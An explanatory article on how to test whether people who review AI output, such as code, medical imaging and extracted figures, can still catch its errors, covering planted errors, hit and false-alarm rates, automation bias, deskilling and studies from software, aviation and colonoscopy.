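# Measuring whether people can still detect AI errors: how to test for lost checking skill

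## What it means to measure the detection of AI errors

Measuring the detection of AI errors means testing how well people find mistakes in an AI system's output, such as a computer program, a medical reading or a translation. People who work with AI spend less time producing such things and more time judging them. Studies of skill loss under AI have usually tested whether people can still do the work once the AI is taken away. Finding out whether they can still catch and repair the AI's mistakes requires a different test.

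Suppose an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits code with little human direction, changes a company's program for charging bank cards. If the connection to the bank times out, the program now waits two seconds and sends the charge again. Retrying carries a known risk of charging the customer twice, because the bank may have received the first request and only its reply was lost. Programmers guard against this by giving each charge a unique reference number, which lets the bank's computers recognise a repeat and ignore it. The agent did this correctly, but a researcher then moved one line so that the program creates a new number for every attempt, and the bank now treats the repeat as a new purchase. The program's automated tests still pass because the simulated bank in them never receives the first request. A reviewer has fifteen minutes to approve the change or object to it.

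The moved line is a planted error (sometimes called a "seeded error"), a mistake that a researcher deliberately puts into AI output to measure whether people detect errors. Once experts have verified that the agent's original version is correct, it can serve as a clean case, which the researcher uses to count objections to correct work.

### Doing the work and checking it

The researcher could test the same reviewer in other ways. In a test of unaided work, she gets a description of the problem and an empty file, and writes the change herself without AI. In unaided checking, she judges the AI agent's code without an automated checker or AI assistant. In aided checking, she judges it with such help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer, run by the company's Claude model, that examines proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they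 are merged. An engineer who approves a change with Claude's comments on the screen is doing aided checking. According to the company's retrospective analysis, running this reviewer on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. When the reviewer writes the payment change herself, she has to decide where the reference number comes from, and that makes her think about repeats. When she reads the agent's version, the agent has already made that decision. She sees a reference number and a retry loop, which is everything she would look for, so she approves the change. Her colleague from customer support might catch the error even though he could not write the payment program from scratch. After years of double-charge complaints, he goes straight to the reference number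 and sees that it changes with each retry. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes between execution, which is producing a first version of something, and evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use.

The gap between aided and unaided detection can be even larger. Gan and Gan built an economic model of an organisation that decides how much checking practice to pay for while an automated checker does much of the routine work. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With the strongest, it detects 99.3 percent while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it fails. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working, so the organisation in the model stops paying to maintain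 that skill. These are simulated outcomes from parameters the modellers chose, and they don't show how fast real reviewers decline. They do show why a high score with the checker switched on is poor evidence of people's own ability to detect errors.

Suppose the reviewer fails the unaided check. If she would have passed it three years ago but has since lost the skill because the agent and the checker left her little occasion to use it, this is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. A colleague who joined the company last year and learned programming with an agent writing most of the code may fail in the same way without having lost anything. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. The test result alone can't distinguish the two. A researcher needs the reviewer's own earlier score to establish deskilling, and can look for never-skilling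 by comparing the colleague with people who trained without AI.

### Four results of a check

Each time a reviewer accepts or objects to a piece of AI output, the outcome falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a planted error | Hit | Miss |
| Clean case | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that she flags. If she reads 20 flawed changes and 20 clean ones, and flags 15 of the flawed and 2 of the clean, her hit rate is 75 percent and her false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

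Missed errors do the visible damage, but the bottom row of the table matters too, because a reviewer who rejected all 40 changes would have a perfect hit rate and be useless. A smaller shift towards rejection also raises the hit rate. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strongest checker can raise its detection at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no gain in skill, by tolerating false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5. In a study that reported only hits, this would look like a large improvement in the reviewers. Researchers therefore distinguish between sensitivity (d′), which is how well a reviewer tells flawed output from sound output, and criterion (c), which is how much evidence of a problem she requires before she objects.

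The table also leaves out why a reviewer objected. If she objects to the payment change because she dislikes the name of a variable, that counts as a hit even though she hasn't found the mistake. A study therefore has to score separately whether reviewers notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

Much of the existing research on people checking machines concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the automation doesn't flag. Psychologists call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In the payment case, suppose the automated checker reports that the change is safe to repeat. According to the bank's manual, which the reviewer has open, a new reference number means a new charge. If she follows the checker anyway,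 she makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that the checker doesn't report whether the change is safe to repeat, and only lists two untidy comments elsewhere in the file. If she fixes the comments and approves the change without looking further, she makes an error of omission.

Following bad advice can also produce a false alarm, when the checker wrongly flags a clean case and the reviewer accepts the flag, whereas omission can only produce misses. Gan and Gan, summarising a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, report that experts make both kinds of error and that training or instructions have not prevented them. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of the problem.

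A reviewer working with automation may miss an error for reasons other than fading skill. Gan and Gan distinguish three problems: she may have lost track of what is going on, she may leave the judgement to the machine, or she may no longer have the skill to judge.

Human-factors researchers call the expert's problem a loss of situation awareness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines as the perception and comprehension of the relevant states of one's surroundings. The agent may have changed the payment program forty times this month, and the reviewer followed none of it. She assumes that another part of the program still creates the reference number, as it did in the spring. She still understands payments, and would probably find the moved line if she had an hour to read the recent changes. The paper cites interviews with developers who, while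 supervising coding agents, had become mentally distant from the code they were supposed to review and had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems in it.

A reviewer can also miss an error because she defers to the AI. She knows the program and could find the error, but she relies on the agent's summary or the passing tests instead of checking for herself. The developers in those interviews did this when they assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code which passed its tests was correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A researcher can therefore test for deference by hiding the summary and the checker's verdict until the reviewer has given her own judgment. If she catches the error under these conditions, she already had the skill to find it.

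In the last case, the reviewer has read the recent history, has seen no verdict from any machine, and has enough time, but still misses a faulty line that she would once have caught. Only this case is deskilling. Identifying it requires an earlier score, because without one her failure could equally be never-skilling, or the error could be a hard one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's capability and the interventions available to her.

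The three problems make one another worse. A reviewer who defers for two years gets two years less practice, and a reviewer who has lost some competence has better reason to defer. The problems are therefore hard to separate after the fact, which is why so much of the available evidence is ambiguous. If people in a one-afternoon experiment miss many planted errors when an AI endorses the flawed answer, the experiment has measured their deference that afternoon. The result may be important, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

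### The origin of the concern

The worry long predates present-day AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from aircraft flight decks. She started from the jobs that engineers leave to people after automating everything they can. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on skills that the operator used to practice all day and now hardly uses.

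Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor an automated process can lose both physical and mental skills. Studies had shown that an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner again. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and operators develop the knowledge they need to diagnose faults only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Bainbridge also anticipated what is now called never-skilling. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and those plants were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

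She treated losing track of the current state of the process as a separate problem. She observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no time to do this, however skilled he is. Monitoring also fails because people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens, and because they stop checking automation that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

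The half-hour limit applies less directly to checking AI output than the points about knowledge and feedback do, because it comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, whereas a code reviewer has a new document to read every few minutes. Bainbridge described another problem that also applies more directly, and she considered it more serious than boredom. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious standard for judging those decisions and can only ask whether they seem acceptable. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. However, her paper is short and conceptual, and it contains no experiment on whether people who monitor automation lose the ability to detect faults. She also used "deskilled" to describe a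 job reduced to monitoring, whereas in the current literature it mostly means a change in the person.

### AI-written code and its reviewers

The question became pressing first in software. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it is a reasonable measure of how much code passes through human review. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it. At Google, AI was generating 75 percent of new code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, with engineers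 approving the result, according to a statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

People also still step in while the work is under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

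None of these figures measures how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch, and ordinary workplace records cannot supply that number. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, come as close as such records allow. They followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and compared how the work changed after adoption. Where firms took up coding agents, reviews lasted longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Perhaps the reviewers were catching more mistakes. The agents may equally have been making more mistakes, with reviewers catching a smaller share than before, or the reviewers may have become quicker to object to sound code. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many errors the code changes contained, whereas a researcher who plants errors knows the number.

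## Whether checking is lost before the ability to do the work

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people who supervise AI agents lose the judgement and knowledge they need to supervise them. A stronger claim is that checking is the skill most at risk, so people lose it while they can still do the work. On this view, after two years of approving the agent's code, the payment reviewer could still write a safe retry herself in an afternoon, but she would no longer notice the moved line in the agent's version.

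Whether people lose the ability to check before the ability to do the work affects what to test. If the two abilities fade together, a company can measure one and infer the other, so it could simply take the AI away for a day and see how people manage. If checking goes first, people could do well that day and still have become worse at catching errors. To show that checking goes first, a researcher would have to test the same people on both skills before they began working with AI and again later, and find that they still do the work as well as before but catch fewer errors. Each skill needs its own earlier score because a ten-point drop on a programming exam is not comparable to a ten-point drop in the share of errors caught.

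### Practice, feedback and fading

Engineers learn what broken code looks like largely by breaking it. A programmer who leaves a reference number out of a payment program and sees a test charge go through twice will look for reference numbers afterwards. An engineer whose agent writes the code has fewer of these mistakes to learn from. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that automation gives people fewer occasions to seek evidence, consider other views and be sceptical. They rely partly on developers' own reports and partly on a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with a language model, with a search engine or alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the essay study as suggestive at most, because a published comment documented problems with its analysis and reporting.

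Lost practice alone isn't enough to support the stronger claim, though. The engineer reviews code all day but has almost stopped writing it, so judging by hours of practice, she should lose her writing skill first.

Feedback might reverse that order. A programmer who makes a mistake often gets an error message within seconds, while a reviewer who approves a faulty change usually hears nothing. If customers complain about double charges three weeks later, the complaints go to the support desk, and whoever repairs the program may never look up who approved it. But when the reviewer wrongly objects to sound code, a colleague explains her mistake the same day. Because she hears about her false alarms but seldom about her misses, she could become slower to object without getting better at telling good code from bad. Gan and Gan note that how much people learn from an activity depends on feedback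 and on their involvement. How far this applies will vary by workplace. A hospital department that compares its readings with later biopsy results gives its doctors the feedback that the code reviewer lacks.

A further argument comes from research on how skills fade. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled earlier studies of people who had gone without practice. Skills decay with disuse, and according to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy decays faster than skill at physical ones. Checking a program is cognitive and depends on accuracy, but so is writing one. The finding can therefore suggest that checking fades before doing only where the work is partly manual, as it is in flying or surgery.

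Researchers have studied this in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was largely intact, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, which Margondai and colleagues summarise as situation awareness, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Diagnosing a failure resembles checking, because the pilot has to realise that something is wrong. After years of working with automation, these pilots therefore did better at a manual task than at a task close to error detection.

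But the experiment tested each pilot in only one period. Without scores from before the pilots relied on automation, we can't tell whether their diagnosis had declined more than their handling or had always been weaker. Manual skills also fade eventually without practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flight experience did.

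### How a better checker lowers the value of skill

In these arguments, people lose skill without anyone intending it, but in Gan and Gan's economic model the organisation deliberately lets them lose it, for sensible reasons. The organisation gets evidence about a possible error from elementary checks that need no special expertise, from the reviewer's trained skill, and from an automated checker. The sum of this evidence determines what share of errors the organisation catches while rejecting 5 percent of sound work. More evidence always increases that share, but only slightly once the organisation catches nearly all errors.

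The parameters of their illustration are enough to calculate how this affects the value of training. The illustration measures skill in units of squared sensitivity (d′). If a reviewer with no training in this kind of error gains one unit of skill, detection rises from about 47 to 59 percent when she works beside the weakest checker, and from 99.1 to 99.4 percent beside the strongest. When the checker is out of action, the same unit raises detection from about 13 to 30 percent. Practice costs money in the model because it means doing by hand some routine work that the AI would do faster, and beside the strongest checker that spending barely improves detection while the checker is working.

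The simulated organisations follow this logic over a long spell in which the checker works. Then it fails, and they begin retraining at once.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
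| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no task-specific training would catch 12.6 percent of the errors, so the organisation with the strongest checker has little skill left when it needs it. Its approach is still reasonable, because averaged over working and failed periods it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker.

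These figures are model outputs, not data. The substitution behind them assumes that human skill adds information while the checker is working and that the two sources of information don't overlap. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, which could reverse the incentive. Skill and the checker can also reinforce each other over a range where detection is under one half, if the share of sound work the organisation may reject is below about 2.3 percent.

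The model provides a good reason to expect checking skill to decline as checkers improve, but not to expect it to decline before the ability to do the work, because the model includes only one human skill. Staff in the model maintain their ability to check partly by doing some of the routine work themselves, so when they decide to hand that work over, they lose practice at both doing and checking.

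### Learning to find errors with an AI assistant

The experiment that comes closest to error detection in software studied people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. The first was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second retrieved records and had to handle missing ones. Half the participants worked without AI, and the rest had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked.

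Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The assistant had saved its users about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

The quiz contained questions on concepts, on reading code, and on debugging, which meant identifying and diagnosing errors. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on reading. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that both groups had read plenty of code, but those without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This fits the argument that people learn to recognise mistakes by making them. But Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown in advance, and fourteen questions divided among three types leave only a handful of each,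 so the ranking of the gaps needs further research before it can be treated as established.

Recordings of the participants' screens showed large differences within the AI group. The four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code averaged 24 percent on the quiz, the lowest for any pattern of use. The four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent, almost the same as the people without AI. The two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86 percent. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway. Still, the figures suggest that the effect of using AI depends on how people use it. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with coding agents, which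 don't require the user to spend time writing questions.

The experiment shows weaker learning rather than decay, so it is evidence about never-skilling. None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill with it to lose, and the whole session took about an hour. The experiment also can't show whether checking suffers more than doing, because the quiz had no questions on writing code. Shen and Tamkin left them out so that syntax errors, which are easy to fix with a search or an AI query, would not affect the scores.

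People taking an unaided test may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to verify that people complied.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence about skills people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, whether an examination used AI depended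 on its date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

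Critics have concentrated on whether the two sets of patients were comparable. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, and more of them had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustment probably missed some differences. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. The mix of patients also changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods.

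In the study's second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on, below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had any AI. If the system helps as much as most trials suggest, this too would be easier to explain by a change in the patients or the workload than by lost skill alone.

The study also included only 19 doctors, so a few could strongly affect the overall result. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, and the men's fall could be chance. By simple arithmetic, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

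Among the secondary outcomes, the average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, which is the same proportion as in the main measure. This drop was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out chance, so the result does not show that there was no decline. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall at all. Margondai and colleagues consider these results difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The result for advanced adenomas is the stronger objection, and it suggests that any loss was confined to the less dangerous growths.

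Even a real decline is not necessarily deskilling. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that reliance on AI left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That would be a change in effort, which a doctor could reverse the next day by looking more carefully. Data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, would have helped to distinguish hurry from lost skill, but the researchers had none.

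Other doctors wrote to the journal with different interpretations of the study. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors in the study had shifted their skill from spotting polyps to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel, because people practise spotting polyps less once a tool does it reliably. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors wait for the tool's marks instead of searching systematically, and that trainees may never learn to search. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

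Later studies have not found the decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, matching patients examined with and without AI on recorded characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. The improvement could have come from three more years of experience rather than from the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls the result reassuring but notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

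A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, than those using it. The letter attributes this to the AI's marks drawing doctors towards trivial growths. If so, the AI was affecting doctors' attention while it was on, which is a separate issue from whether they keep their skill when it is off.

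A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), covered 5,013 examinations by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. With the AI on, the inexperienced group's polyp detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. When they later worked without it, their rate was 36.3 percent, not significantly different from their starting rate. Neither group declined significantly, but the experienced doctors had not measurably benefited from the AI, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

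The colonoscopy studies make a general, rapid loss of detection skill look unlikely, though some doctors or centres may still have lost skill. The studies also don't test how well doctors check AI output, because a doctor working with the system off is looking for growths unaided and has no AI output to judge. The two tasks overlap, since only a doctor who can find an adenoma unaided will notice when the AI fails to mark one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, argues for this reason that recognising AI errors depends on unaided competence, though it states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. But checking also requires a doctor to reject false marks on healthy tissue and to avoid assuming that an unmarked screen shows nothing abnormal. To test those abilities, a researcher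 would have to show doctors recorded examinations with some of the AI's marks removed and others added, and no study described here did that.

### Reasons to expect checking to last

A sceptic could reply that the ability to check work and the ability to do it are too closely linked for people to lose one without the other. The payment reviewer has to know what the reference number is for to see why the moved line is dangerous, and she needs the same knowledge to write the program. Shen and Tamkin's results are compatible with this view, since the people who had used AI did worse on every type of question. But their quiz was poorly suited to finding separate skills. They had refined it so that every question correlated sufficiently with the total score, which is good practice for measuring one ability but tends to eliminate questions on which people do better or worse than their total score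 would suggest.

Reviewing may also be a form of practice. An engineer who reads several times as much code as she did two years ago sees more designs and more kinds of mistakes than she would by writing her own. Whether she learns from them depends on feedback, which AI can improve or worsen. When the system marks a polyp that a doctor has overlooked, the doctor learns of the miss within a second, which almost never happened before AI. This may be why the stronger doctors in the study by Okumura and colleagues improved even in rooms without AI, although the study was not designed to identify the cause. A reviewer can get similar feedback by writing down her own verdict before she opens the automated checker's report.

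People may also keep the ability to judge work they can no longer produce. The customer-support colleague who spots the changing reference number could never write the payment program. An engineer who has forgotten Trio's syntax may still see that two operations will collide. The ability to do the work would be lost first if it depends on many details that fade quickly, while judgement depends on knowing how things go wrong. Research on older tools gives this view some support. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They add that a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a generative system takes over the composition too, so the precedent may not apply.

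Finally, people might get better at finding AI errors by working with AI. Someone who uses a coding agent every day could learn that it tends to pass its own tests but mishandle timeouts, and could check the timeouts first. Mitchell and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow and authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their argument is a reason to doubt that people will adapt, but it is not a measurement of whether they do. The colonoscopy studies show at most that doctors who had worked with AI became better at finding polyps. To test whether they also became better at finding the AI's errors, a researcher would have to give the same flawed outputs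 to people with much and little experience of the system, then retest the less experienced group once they had caught up.

### Which findings bear directly on the claim

No study here tested the same people on both doing a job and checking an AI's version of it, before and after they had worked with AI, so which ability is lost first remains an open question. The simulator study by Casner and colleagues made the right comparison, between error diagnosis and manual performance in the same pilots, but it lacks earlier scores. Budzyń and colleagues, and those who followed them, have earlier scores but tested only unaided work. Shen and Tamkin measured an ability that reviewers of AI code need, but in people who were learning it for the first time.

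This is a reason to give reviewers a short test of unaided work every time they take the checking test. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a fall in checking scores was specific to checking or part of a general loss of skill.

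## Defining the checking task and the test conditions

To test whether its reviewers still catch AI errors, a company must first decide which errors count, who must catch them, how quickly, and with what evidence. For the payment program, it might decide that the engineer who approves a change must find any fault that could charge a customer twice. She would have fifteen minutes and could use the code, its history, the tests and the bank's manual, but no AI. Changing any of these terms can change her score even if her skill stays the same.

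### Errors, reviewers, deadlines and evidence

People who reliably catch one kind of error may miss another. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against the tables in company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures. They caught 82 percent of figures with slips such as a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke the reporting rules, although the rules appeared on the same screen. A company that tested its staff on wrong digits would learn little about whether they notice a misapplied rule. Gan and Gan add that the test cases should resemble those that reviewers would face if the automated checker failed. A checker may fail because the work has come to include cases it was never validated for, and these would be unfamiliar to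 the reviewers too.

The company should test the people whose approval lets a change through. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Prior experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So if junior staff approve most changes, testing the senior engineers will overstate how well the company catches errors.

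The time limit should also match the time that reviewers have at work. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, but a reviewer who can find a fault in twenty minutes will fail a fifteen-minute test despite having the skill. The researcher should record how long each decision takes, because reviewers might catch as many errors as before but need twice as long, and that change wouldn't be visible in the hit rate.

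The evidence participants can use determines what kind of checking the test measures. The programmers in this study could read the requirements, edit the code and run it with their own inputs. In one task, the agent had to write code to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. If participants couldn't run the code, they would have had to find the fault by reading alone.

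They could also ask the agent to check its own work, so this was aided checking. A researcher who wants to measure unaided checking has to prevent that and decide whether to allow web search, since search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results. Removing one AI tool doesn't make the remaining evidence independent. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A reviewer who misses the fault because they followed an outdated bank manual has not shown a lack of skill.

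### The instruction and the required response

Even with these choices settled, the wording of the instruction can greatly change the result. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review the same 160 lines of code, which registered new users for a web service. No AI was involved. The researchers had planted two security flaws: the program wrote the user's password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

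Of the 33 developers who received no special instruction, one found the logged password and seven found the use of MD5. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the logged password and 25 found the use of MD5. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for experience and familiarity with such flaws. Giving developers a security checklist as well did not significantly improve detection. Developers without the instruction most often said they missed the logged password because they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure and readability of the code. Three said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility.

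An instruction to "review this change" measures both whether a reviewer thinks to look for a fault and whether she can recognise it. An instruction to find anything that could charge a customer twice mostly measures whether she can recognise the fault. The vague version is closer to daily work, so a company may want to use both. But a lower score on the vague version could mean only that the reviewer now leaves security to an automated scanner. The researcher also has to keep the wording the same at every test date.

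The response required of reviewers can affect the results in the same way. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other half, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. The extra work made them less willing to reject figures but no worse at judging them. If a researcher asked reviewers only to flag errors in the first year but also to correct them in the third, the extra work alone could lower the hit rate.

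### Four test conditions

With the task fixed, the researcher can vary what the reviewer sees. The table assumes that the errors stay equally hard between tests.

| Condition | What the reviewer does | What a later fall in score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Writes the payment change herself | She has lost skill at the work, which may or may not affect her checking |
| Unaided checking | Judges the agent's code without a checker | She has lost checking skill, makes less effort, or trusts the agent more |
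| Aided checking | Judges the code with the checker's report on the screen | Any of the above, or she defers more to the checker, or the checker has got worse |
| Judging the case first | Gives her own answer, sees the AI's, then gives a final answer | Fewer correct first answers suggest lost competence, and more abandoned correct answers suggest deference |

The last condition works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a tissue sample contains cancer. It lets the researcher see what the person would have decided alone. Many studies lack this information and still draw conclusions about deference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. By this definition, a doctor who cannot recognise a tumour and one who recognised it but deferred to the AI are both over-relying.

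*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition from earlier research that requires the person to answer before seeing the AI's advice. If her first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, changing her answer is over-reliance, and keeping it is correct self-reliance. If her first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, changing her answer is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. When her first answer and the advice agree, the researcher can't infer anything about reliance, so a case where both are wrong in the same way is evidence only about her competence.

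The choice of definition can change what a study appears to show. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without an AI system, in two periods four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7 percent with the AI and 83.2 percent without it. Because each pathologist diagnosed every case under both conditions, a trial like this can show whether someone who repeated an AI error got the same case right alone. Suppose 100 diagnoses repeated such an error, and in 80 of them the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. The broad definition would count all 100 as over-reliance. The narrower one, using the unaided diagnosis in place of a first answer, would count only 20. In the other 80, the pathologist would probably have been wrong even if she had ignored the AI. Such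 a trial can't show whether she could have got those cases right earlier in her career.

Where the answer is a number, the researcher can measure how far the person moves towards the AI. The usual measure, the weight of advice, divides the change in her estimate by the distance between the AI's estimate and her first one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

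If a pathologist first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60 percent, and she settles on 50 percent, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate.

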